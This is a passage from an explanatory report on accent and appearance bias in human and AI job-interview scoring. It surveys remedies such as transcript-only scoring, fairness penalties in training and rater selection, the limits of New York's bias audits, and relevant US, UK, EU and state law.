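The warning reduced the gap between the accents the most, and did so most consistently. The other four helped only some raters or some candidates, and none made the bias worse.

The ranking of the five strategies is less certain than it sounds. According to Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training*, the other four strategies all rely on first making people aware of accent bias. So they included much the same warning plus something extra, and it would be odd if the extra part did harm. With about 80 people in each group, two equally good strategies could differ by 0.3 standard deviations by chance. The better-supported conclusion is that the warning helps and that adding to it has no proven benefit.

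The project recommends telling interviewers, in a statement of about 80 words, that research has found a preference for standard accents in the UK, and asking them to focus on "the knowledge and skills of the candidate, not their accent". Employers could show the statement before every interview at almost no cost. This would be wise because the raters in the experiment marked three candidates straight after reading it, and the effect may not last until later interviews.

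Some raters may have adjusted their marks only to avoid looking prejudiced. In the larger public survey, older listeners in the South and Midlands marked the south-eastern accents down only if they cared little about appearing prejudiced. The rater's motive hardly matters to the candidate if the mark is fairer. But an interviewer who worries only about looking prejudiced may find another reason to reject someone, such as poor "cultural fit".

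### Taking the candidate's side

Another approach is to ask interviewers to imagine the candidate's point of view. In an online experiment, 179 working adults in the United States imagined they were hiring a tax accountant and listened to a candidate's voicemail. Half heard a woman with a Mandarin accent, and the other half heard a native English speaker. The experimenters told some listeners to consider the candidate's perspective and others to be objective.

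People told to be objective still rated the accented candidate lower for ability and trust, much as the commitment to objective criteria had mixed results in Britain. The difference almost disappeared among people told to take her perspective.

The size of the improvement is doubtful. With about 45 people in each of the four groups, the accent gap would have to change by nearly 0.6 standard deviations to stand out clearly from chance, which is more than the average accent penalty itself. Effects large enough to be detected in such a small experiment tend to be overestimates. The experiment also used only one speaker per accent, and the two women's voices may have differed in other ways.

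Taking the candidate's perspective also raised ability ratings for the native speaker. If it makes interviewers more generous to everyone, they should do it for every candidate, because doing it only for accented candidates would give them an advantage over equally good native speakers.

### Structured interviews and the first few minutes

The evidence that structured interviews reduce accent bias is mostly indirect. In the German telephone experiment, the accent penalty was smaller at firms with more standardised recruitment, and the gap between Black and White candidates' ratings is smaller in structured interviews than in unstructured ones. Both results are consistent with structure reducing bias, but neither isolates the effect of asking everyone the same questions.

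Structuring an interview doesn't fully remove the effect of first impressions either. HCAMag's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds* describes a 2016 study by Brian Swider of the University of Florida and his team, in which every candidate answered the same 12 questions in the same order. The impression a candidate made during small talk was strongly related to their marks for the first few questions but basically unrelated to their marks for the last few.

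This pattern suggests that interviewers gradually replaced their first impression with evidence. But the questions always came in the same order, so the later ones may have tested skills that don't show in small talk. Varying the question order between candidates would settle this.

If a good opening chat adds 0.6 points to each of the first four answers, the average over 12 questions rises by 0.2. Swider says such differences moved candidates into or out of the top 20%, who got a second interview. He suggests rating candidates more often during the interview, using several raters, and giving less weight to early exchanges that reflect rapport more than substance.

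An asynchronous video interview avoids this problem because it has no small talk, but the recording still includes the candidate's voice and face. In Swider's newer meta-analysis of 145 studies, first impressions depended most on how people communicated, including their intonation and facial expressions. Appearance came next, and what they said or had on their CVs mattered least.

Changing raters' behaviour also helps software trained on their marks, so a reminder in the rating instructions would be one of the easiest improvements a developer could make.

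### Scoring only the words

Most technical remedies start by removing voice and face data from the model's input, as HireVue did when it moved to scoring transcripts. This can have little effect on accuracy. In the mock interviews that Booth and colleagues studied, removing voice and face data lowered the correlation by only 0.01 and brought the adverse impact ratio between men and women back above 0.8.

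Scoring from a transcript removes the direct effect of accent and looks, including any associations that a multimodal model has with a voice or face. Training labels can still be biased if the raters watched the recordings, but developers could avoid this by having the raters mark transcripts instead. The British lawyers' marks for spoken answers closely matched other lawyers' marks for the written answers, which shows that this is workable for some jobs. For telephone support, though, the employer would need a separate test of whether callers can understand the candidate.

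Transcripts also preserve dialect. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* cites research in which language models gave lower employability scores to speakers of African American English. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. An employer could have software rewrite every answer in standard English before scoring, but the rewriting might improve a vague answer or lose a detail from a good one.

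### Giving everyone the same voice

Re-voicing removes the accent but keeps the answer audible. Software can, for example, read the transcript aloud in a neutral accent, as Taveras and colleagues did for half of the employers in their study. The accent penalty they found therefore also directly measures how much re-voicing can help when a person rates the answer.

The software's task in that experiment was easier than it would be in an interview, because each worker read a paragraph whose wording the researchers already knew. In an interview, the software would have to get the words from speech recognition. If it transcribed "calmed" as "called", the new voice would clearly say "called", and the listener would have no reason to suspect an error.

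Accent conversion changes the recording itself rather than relying on the transcript. *AccentCanvas* (2026) describes a system that can convert accents in either direction. When converting speech towards a native accent, it ranked first among the systems tested on an automatic measure of sound quality and second in listeners' ratings of naturalness. However, removing an accent does not guarantee producing the intended one. When adding a foreign accent, a rival system removed more of the American accent but came less close to the requested accent. A half-converted voice could sound odd enough to lower a candidate's score.

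Replacing the voice does not hide the candidate's face, so the employer would have to hide that too. The employer would also need to re-voice every candidate, since using an artificial voice only for accented speakers would identify them. Re-voicing also removes whatever the original voice revealed about speaking skill. Neither Taveras and colleagues nor *AccentCanvas* tested whether ratings of re-voiced interview answers predict job performance, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

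### Removing words that widen the gap

A model can find proxies even in a transcript. If supervisors rate women's work more highly than men's, the phrase "my husband" can help the model predict their ratings because it usually identifies a woman, even though it has nothing to do with the job.

Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, tested two ways of dealing with such features. All five researchers worked at HireVue. They used transcripts of four answers from each of 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs at one American organisation. The organisation hired 13,518 of them and later rated their teaching. The researchers trained a model to predict those ratings from 16,285 features, most of which recorded whether the applicant had used a particular word.

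Before any remedy, the model's scores correlated at 0.56 with the ratings. The gap between Black and White applicants was 0.62 standard deviations in the model's scores and 0.44 in the ratings.

One remedy was to delete the features that most widened the gaps between groups relative to how much they contributed to the predictions. The researchers deleted the 100 features with the highest ratio of gap to contribution, retrained the model and repeated the process 40 times. This is a better criterion than whether a feature reveals a person's group, since a word can reveal someone's group without lowering their score. But the method can still delete words that indicate good teaching, and the retrained model will rely on other words that carry the same information as the deleted ones.

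Booth and colleagues deleted the features that best revealed gender from their mock interview data. They found that this gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness when the model used words, voice and face, but that using words alone did almost as well. *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020) instead suggests starting with features that have a causal link to a good answer, and also checks the resulting models for bias by race and gender.

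### Penalising the gap during training

The other remedy that Rottman and colleagues tested keeps every feature but changes what the model tries to achieve. An ordinary model looks for the weights that make its errors as small as possible. Theirs minimised

Σ(y − ŷ)² + αΣw² + βΣ(group's average ŷ − overall average ŷ)²

where y is a teacher's actual rating, ŷ is the predicted one and w is the weight on a feature. The first term is the prediction error. The second keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit accidents in the data. The third grows when any group's average score moves away from the overall average, and β sets how much this matters. With β at zero, the model ignores the gaps. The researchers included sex, ethnicity and age in the penalty at the same time.

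The table shows results for applicants who weren't in the training data. The last column applies the bell-curve calculation to an employer that passes 20% of White applicants.

| Remedy | Correlation with teaching ratings | Black–White gap in scores | Black applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.62 | 7% |
| 1,000 features deleted | 0.51 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 4,000 features deleted | 0.42 | 0.07 | 18% |
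| Penalty, β = 1 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 14% |
| Penalty, β = 3 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Penalty, β = 100 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 19% |

The penalty is a better remedy than deleting features. At a correlation of about 0.5, it leaves a gap of 0.13, compared with 0.34 for deletion. It can reduce the weight on a useful word instead of removing the word entirely, as deletion does. It also stops training from favoring substitute features.

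Raising β from 0 to 3 cuts the gap by about four fifths and lowers the correlation by 0.06. Raising it from 3 to 100 cuts the gap by only another 0.08 and lowers the correlation by another 0.02. The loss of correlation could be quite different elsewhere, because a correlation of 0.56 is unusually high, more than twice the average that Liff and colleagues found in HireVue's later validation study.

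### When is a loss of accuracy a real loss?

The accuracy figures in the table assume that the teaching ratings are correct. If supervisors underrated Black teachers, some of the apparent loss in accuracy occurs because the penalised model reproduces less of their bias, but if the ratings were fair, the model overrates Black applicants.

Rottman and colleagues found that, relative to the supervisors' ratings, the original model overrated Black teachers by 0.13 standard deviations and the model with the strongest penalty overrated them by 0.42. The larger figure is almost the entire gap in the supervisors' ratings. This is expected, because once a model gives two groups the same average score, any difference in their ratings must show up as prediction error. The calculation can't show whether the model or the supervisors were wrong.

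For accents, a matched-guise experiment with the same raters could help answer that and would show a developer roughly how much of the gap to remove. No comparable test exists for a supervisor's opinion of a year's teaching.

Even a real loss of accuracy may be worth accepting. In *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration*, Olenick and Somaraju argue that the usual comparison underestimates what an employer gains from a diverse workforce. The correlation measures only how well scores predict each person's own performance, so it leaves out any benefit to the group.

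### The penalty needs to know who has an accent

Developers can't reduce a scoring gap that they don't measure. Rottman and colleagues had software estimates of applicants' sex, ethnicity and age but no accent labels, and ethnicity is a poor substitute for accent.

Suppose a quarter of Hispanic candidates have a non-standard accent, and raters take 0.46 off their marks but rate everyone else fairly. The average Hispanic candidate is then 0.115 behind non-Hispanic candidates. A model could close that average gap by rewarding words that Hispanic candidates tend to use, which would add 0.115 to every Hispanic candidate's score. But the candidates with a non-standard accent would still be 0.345 behind, and Hispanic candidates with a standard accent would be 0.115 ahead of non-Hispanic candidates.

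To target the accent penalty, developers would need listeners or accent-recognition software to label the accents in the training recordings. To target attractiveness bias, they would need similar ratings of the recorded candidates' looks. They would need these labels only during training, so nobody would have to classify a new candidate's accent or face.

This is an important advantage over adjusting scores separately for each group. *A Survey on Safe Multi-Modal Learning System* (2024) describes one such method that Booth and colleagues tried, gender-norming, which puts men's and women's features on separate scales before training. Rottman and colleagues rule out such methods for American employers because the methods apply different standards to different groups.

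The penalty can also miss a gap in one job when jobs are pooled. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, used data from 156 employers and found gaps in individual positions that disappeared in the overall average.

### Choosing different raters

More varied raters can reduce bias in the training labels, but only if they don't share the same preference. If eight raters out of ten take off 0.5 points for an accent and the other two take off 0.1, the average penalty is 0.42. With five of each, the average falls to 0.30.

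It isn't obvious which raters to recruit. Teodorescu and colleagues found that raters' attitudes affect their marks, but the Berlin meta-analysis found that people with non-standard speech were no more lenient than others. Younger listeners were fairer in the British survey, but choosing raters by age would be crude and perhaps unlawful.

Developers could instead test a panel with matched recordings before using its marks. Suppose each rater hears 20 answers in a standard accent and 20 equally good ones in a non-standard accent. The margin of error for one rater's accent penalty would be about 0.6 standard deviations, which is too large for choosing individual raters. For the average penalty across a panel of 30, it would be about 0.11, which is small enough to show whether the panel as a whole is seriously biased.

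Using a varied group of raters also has a drawback, because raters who see things differently agree less. If any two raters' marks correlate at 0.5, averaging four raters gives a reliability of 0.8. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the same reliability takes six raters, which raises the rating budget by half.

Checking the labels against candidates' recorded characteristics is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. *AVI-Personality* (2026), which describes a new collection of recorded interviews, tested whether the ratings varied with candidates' age, gender, education and ethnicity. For one personality trait, gender accounted for about 3% of the variation in observers' ratings. That could be bias or a real difference between the men and women in the sample. The check didn't include accent.

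### Better transcripts

Improving speech recognition is the only remedy here that should make scores both fairer and more accurate. Developers can train it on more varied speakers, and employers can choose the service that works best for their own applicants' accents. But the benefit to average scores is limited. In Amazon's study of spoken answers, most of the gap between White participants and Asian participants from non-English-speaking countries was already in the human marks, so perfect transcripts could remove at most the 0.12 standard deviations that the software added.

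Transcription errors could matter much more to a candidate if the transcript leaves out a word like "not". For important decisions, an employer could pay people to transcribe the answers. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compared Apple's Siri and Google Assistant with five human experts. The software's accuracy depended on the speaker's first language, but the experts' did not. A cheaper option is to let candidates correct their own transcripts, as long as the employer keeps the recording to check that they haven't improved their answers.

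Better transcripts would also reduce the subtitle errors that lowered speakers' ratings in the experiment by Kadoma and colleagues. Switching the subtitles off would remove that problem immediately, but recruiters who need them, including deaf recruiters, would lose them.

### Using several remedies together

Remedies that act at different points multiply each other's effect because the standardised gap in a trained model's scores is roughly b × R² / √q. Here b is the raters' accent penalty, R² is the share of accent that the features capture, and q is the share of merit that they capture.

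A model that uses voice recordings, with b = 0.46, R² = 1 and q = 0.5, has a gap of 0.65. If switching to transcripts halves R² and lowers q to 0.45, the gap falls to 0.34. If better instructions also halve the raters' penalty, it falls to 0.17. An employer that passes 20% of standard-accent candidates would then pass about 16% of equally good accented candidates, up from 7% with the original system. These inputs are illustrative, but they show why two moderate remedies can reduce the gap more than one expensive one.

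An employer that only prompts a general-purpose model has fewer options. It can't correct training labels or add a penalty during training, because another company has already trained the model. It can still withhold the candidate's voice and face, supply an accurate transcript, and give the model a marking scale with sample answers. It would then have to test the scores to find out whether these steps were enough.

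## Would an audit or the law catch it?

A standard bias audit could easily miss an accent penalty and would almost certainly miss attractiveness bias. Auditors compare groups that employers have on record, and employers rarely record how candidates sound or look. The law protects candidates with foreign accents more than those with regional accents or plain faces, but rejected candidates usually can't tell whether their accent or appearance affected the score.

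### How a tool can pass by race and fail by accent

An auditor takes a tool's past results, sorts the candidates into groups and calculates each group's adverse impact ratio. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires a yearly audit of this kind for automated tools that play a large part in hiring decisions. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor, and the employer must publish the results.

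The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to compare candidates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women and White men. It doesn't require them to compare candidates by accent, first language, national origin, age, disability or appearance.

Suppose software scores 400 White and 400 Asian candidates whose answers are equally good. It passes half of the candidates with a standard accent but only a quarter of those with a non-standard one. Thirty percent of the Asian candidates have a non-standard accent, and 20% of the White candidates have one, perhaps Polish or Russian.

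| | Standard accent | Non-standard accent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White candidates who pass | 160 of 320 (50%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |
| Asian candidates who pass | 140 of 280 (50%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

The adverse impact ratio by race is 42.5/45, or 0.94, which is above the 0.8 warning line. The ratio by accent is 25/50, or 0.5, but nobody calculates it because accents weren't recorded. With these pass rates, the ratio by race would fall below 0.8 only if more than 56% of the Asian candidates had a non-standard accent. Even then, the audit would show a racial gap but not that accent had caused it.

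Attractiveness probably correlates with race and sex even less than accent does. If every group had the same share of attractive people, a tool could pass 20% of attractive candidates and 11% of equally qualified unattractive ones, and every ratio in the audit would still be 1.

An auditor could find an accent penalty without labeling real candidates by running the same answers through the tool in several accents, as in a matched-guise experiment. New York's rules set only a minimum, so an auditor may add this test, but the employer doesn't have to ask for it.

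### Other gaps in New York's audits

When an interview tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, as many do, auditors in New York calculate what share of each group scored above the overall median. This can hide a gap that matters when an employer is selective. If two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations, about 54% of one and 46% of the other will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. But if the employer sets a cutoff that only 5% of the favoured group passes, the ratio is 0.65.

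Small groups can cause false alarms. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, and their ratio is 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The city doesn't require auditors to check whether chance could explain a gap.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) says that auditors can't use software to guess a candidate's race or sex. This avoids wrong guesses, but the comparison excludes candidates who don't state their race or sex, and the audit reports only how many there were. The FAQ also says that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws might.

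The rules also exempt software that only transcribes interviews. If a tool then scores the transcript, the audit covers the score, but the auditor doesn't have to check whether speech recognition made more errors for some groups than for others.

Many employers publish no audit. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than anything else, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. In 2024, researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders can't easily find out.

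### Four million applications

Even when employers record which group applicants belong to, an audit can miss a gap by pooling results from different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The company pymetrics had assessed all of the applicants with online games, not interviews. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, planning and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database by how they played.

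Earlier research by pymetrics staff pooled all the positions and found no ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data, but found some ratios below 0.8 when they examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and this was unlikely to be due to chance, after allowing for the large number of positions they tested.

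| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, because some of them attracted many applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

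Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the difference with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. In the real data they cancelled only partly, so Black applicants were still behind in the pooled figures, but not by enough to cross the warning line.

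New York's rules allow this kind of pooling. An audit may combine data from several employers, even if they used the tool for different types of job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors check each position separately. This would also help detect accent bias, if anyone recorded accents, because an interview scorer might penalise them in sales jobs but not in accounting. But many positions have too few applicants for a reliable comparison.

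About 60% of applicants in the study didn't report their race, and those who did may differ from the rest. A low ratio doesn't prove bias, and the researchers didn't test how well the games predicted job performance. "We don't know what is causing these disparities," says Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. The scores didn't use anyone's accent or face, so the study is evidence about how audits work, not about interview bias.

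It also shows that testing a model before use may not be enough. The company tried to remove group differences from each of its models, and outside researchers it had funded found that seven of them had met this requirement during training. Gaps still appeared among real applicants.

The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were not recommended for any of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An accent penalty in a widely used interview scorer could similarly hurt a candidate at one employer after another.

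### When an American employer may count an accent

No US federal law specifically bans accent discrimination, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and courts treat a foreign accent as closely tied to national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, set out a two-part test in its 2016 guidance. According to Law and the Workplace's *EEOC Issues Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016), an employer may base a decision on an accent if the job requires effective spoken English and the accent materially interferes with the person's ability to communicate in English.

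The Commerce Department tells its managers to distinguish an accent that is merely noticeable from one that interferes with doing the job.

The leading case is *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1989. Manuel Fragante, from the Philippines, had the highest score of 721 people on the written test for a clerk's job at the city's motor vehicle office. The job involved serving the public at a counter and by telephone. After a short interview, the interviewers rejected him because they found his accent hard to understand. The court sided with the city because speaking clearly was part of the job. It also warned that employers could use an accent as a cover for prejudice, and said judges should examine such decisions closely.

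The result shows how much the rule depends on what the interviewers themselves heard. The trial judge had found that the interview lacked proper standards and that its rating sheet was inadequate, but Fragante still lost. If interviewers can honestly mistake their own effort to understand an accent, or their dislike of it, for a problem that customers would have, a judge who asks only whether they were sincere won't detect the mistake.

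Candidates sometimes win. *Language-Based Employment Discrimination* describes *Berke v. Ohio Department of Public Welfare* (1980), in which another appeals court upheld a judgment for a woman who had lost two positions because of her accent.

In November 2025 the EEOC said that customer preference can't justify illegal national origin discrimination, so an American equivalent of the Austrian shop couldn't reject applicants because its customers were prejudiced. Paretti and Asghar report that, under the agency's guidance from that month, treating people differently because of their accent is still national origin discrimination. Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* adds that the 2016 guidance stayed in effect.

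The rule is hard to apply to automated scoring. A model that has learned an accent penalty from its raters applies it whether or not the candidate is hard to understand, and it may apply the same penalty to a programmer and a telephone agent. An employer would struggle to justify that under the two-part test, but the candidate would first have to show that accent had affected the score. Someone with a strong Boston or Texas accent would have an even harder time, because a regional accent doesn't usually indicate a foreign origin.

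### Federal policy on unintended discrimination

Under American law, a candidate can bring two kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the candidate alleges that the employer treated them worse because of a trait such as national origin. In a disparate impact claim, the candidate alleges that a neutral-looking practice shut out one group more than others, whatever the employer intended. If the candidate proves this, the employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business.

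An interviewer who knowingly marks down a Mandarin accent commits disparate treatment. A scoring model with no information labelled "accent" fits disparate impact better. But President Trump signed an order in April 2025 to end the use of disparate impact liability as far as possible, according to Taft's *Executive Order 14281*. In June 2026 the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that moves away from disparate impact claims, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC’s Renewed Focus*.

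Five days later the Justice Department published an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will treat people differently by race to even out the results. Under its reading of Title VII, an employer need only show that a hiring practice is reasonable or useful, while a candidate must show that the practice directly caused the gap in results and identify an equally effective alternative that would narrow it.

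The worry about quotas has some basis, since an employer can always fix a ratio by lowering the standard for one group. But an employer can also narrow a gap by removing an irrelevant input, which treats everyone alike. In Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, for example, leaving out voice and face reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A candidate could cite a result like that as evidence of a fairer alternative, but to prove that a particular tool caused the gap, they would need access to the tool or its data, which candidates rarely have.

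These changes affect which cases federal agencies pursue, but they don't change the statute. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that disparate impact remains in Title VII and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Ogletree Deakins reports that fourteen states have also said they will keep enforcing their civil rights laws against disparate impact.

The agency also planned to withdraw two sets of guidelines: its 1980 guidelines on national origin and, with withdrawal planned for November 2026, the guidelines that contain the 0.8 warning line. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal to withdraw the second set had gone to the White House for review. Without these guidelines, employers would have less official advice on how to defend a selection test, but they could still lose a case over one.

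Audits may also lose some of their data. New York City takes its racial categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers with at least 100 staff report their workforce by race and sex. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish this and related forms, partly because it thinks that routinely counting staff by race may encourage employers to discriminate. If the form is abolished, the city may need to write its own list of categories. Employers could still collect data on race, but without it an audit could not check for differences by race, just as it already cannot for accent.

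### Accents in Britain

Accent isn't one of the nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act 2010, but race is, and the act defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. A candidate with a Polish or Nigerian accent can therefore argue that marking them down for it is race discrimination. In *Carozzi v University of Hertfordshire* (2024), an appeal tribunal held that comments about a Brazilian employee's accent could count as racial harassment even if the speaker's motive wasn't racial.

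A candidate from Birmingham or Liverpool has no such argument, because all the English share a national origin and the act doesn't cover social class. So the law offers little protection to speakers of several of the accents that the British public ranked lowest in the survey by Levon and colleagues. The position is less clear for Multicultural London English, since a speaker might be able to show that marking the accent down particularly disadvantages some ethnic groups.

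### Looks have even less protection

In most places an employer may legally prefer a good-looking candidate, unless the preference amounts to discrimination on another ground, such as sex, age or disability. Exceptions include France, whose labour code bans discrimination based on physical appearance, and the Australian state of Victoria, which protects physical features. In 2020 the lower house of the French parliament also voted to ban discrimination based on accent, but the bill did not become law at the time.

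Washington, D.C. bans discrimination based on personal appearance, including physical characteristics, dress and grooming, though employers may set standards for a business reason if they apply to everyone. Michigan bans discrimination based on height and weight, and New York City has done the same since November 2023. But the city's Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to compare candidates by weight, so a tool could learn to mark down overweight people, as the raters did in Pingitore's experiment, and still pass the audit.

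Interviewers penalise candidates with facial scars or birthmarks. Some of these candidates could bring a claim under British law, which treats a severe disfigurement as a disability, but a candidate who is merely plain-looking could not.

Even where the law covers looks, a candidate would find it hard to prove bias. It is fairly easy to establish that two people differ in race or age, but a tribunal would need something like a panel of people rating their looks to establish that one was better-looking than the other.

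### Rules for automated interviews

The European Union's AI Act bans software that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines apply it to job candidates as well as employees. But the ban doesn't cover software that scores a voice for something else, such as communication skill, and an accent can still affect that score.

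The act also classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or harm people's fundamental rights. Employers will have to arrange human oversight and tell candidates about the system. Examining the training data could get closer to the source of an accent penalty than New York's audit does, because a developer who does it properly has to consider the raters' possible bias. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

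Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell candidates when AI will analyse their recorded video interviews, explain how it works and get their consent. An employer that relies solely on AI to decide who gets an in-person interview must also report the race and ethnicity of those it selects and rejects, though not their accents. Since 1 January 2026, a separate Illinois law has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Candidates don't have to prove intent, which matters more now that federal agencies are avoiding cases based on discriminatory effect alone.

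California's rules come closest to describing the problem. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 state that software analysing a candidate's tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate by race, national origin, sex or disability. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in a dispute. A separate California rule requires employers who base a decision on accent to prove that the accent materially interferes with the job. A candidate who obtained the stored scores and recordings could test whether accent affected the scores.

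In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law that required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI, including hiring tools. Its protected characteristics included limited proficiency in English, which is closer to accent than anything in New York's audit, though many people with a non-standard accent speak perfect English. The state later delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to give legislators time to revise it, so the 2024 text is an unreliable guide to what employers there must do.

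### A deaf applicant's complaint

A case that began in Colorado shows how hard it can be for candidates to learn what scored their interview. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025) gives the applicant's side. D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who speaks English with a deaf accent, had worked seasonally at the software company Intuit since 2019 and received good feedback and yearly bonuses. In spring 2024 her supervisor encouraged her to apply for a manager's position, which required a recorded interview on HireVue's platform.

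Intuit rejected her, and she received feedback to work on communicating concisely and practise active listening. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint on her behalf with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. They argue that speech recognition works worse for deaf and Indigenous speakers and that this lowered her score.

HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint is mistaken because Intuit didn't use an AI-based assessment in this interview. Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The complaint is a request for the agencies to investigate, so neither side's account is an official finding.

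If HireVue is right, the argument about biased scoring fails, and people wrote or chose the feedback. But D.K. also says she asked for human-made captions so she could follow the instructions and questions, and that Intuit refused. That claim doesn't depend on how anyone scored her answers or on disparate impact, since American disability law separately requires employers to make reasonable accommodations.

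A New York audit would have been little help to her. It doesn't compare deaf candidates with others, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could easily include Native Americans.

### What employers know about their tools

Employers may not know much more than candidates do. Natalie Sheard, a law researcher at the University of Melbourne, interviewed 23 recruitment and human resources professionals in Australia for a study published in 2025. Thirteen had used AI hiring systems, most often to screen CVs, followed by assessing video interviews. She found that employers could have trouble explaining how a system had reached its results, which makes it hard for them to spot discrimination or answer a candidate who alleges it.

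Sheard also found that a system's training data may not resemble the people it assesses. Only 6% of one vendor's training data came from Australia and New Zealand. An audit that found no bias among mostly American applicants would be weak evidence of how such a system treats an Australian applicant who grew up speaking Vietnamese. The study had only 23 interviewees, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are.

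Sarah Bana, one of the researchers on the pymetrics study, told Dunham (2026) in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that the legal risk still falls mainly on employers. That may be changing. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software is suing the vendor for race, age and disability discrimination. The judge has ruled that federal law can treat Workday as an employer, because it does screening that its clients would otherwise do. The case isn't about interviews, but if Mobley wins, companies that sell interview scoring will have more reason to test it for accent bias, which they can do far more easily than their customers.
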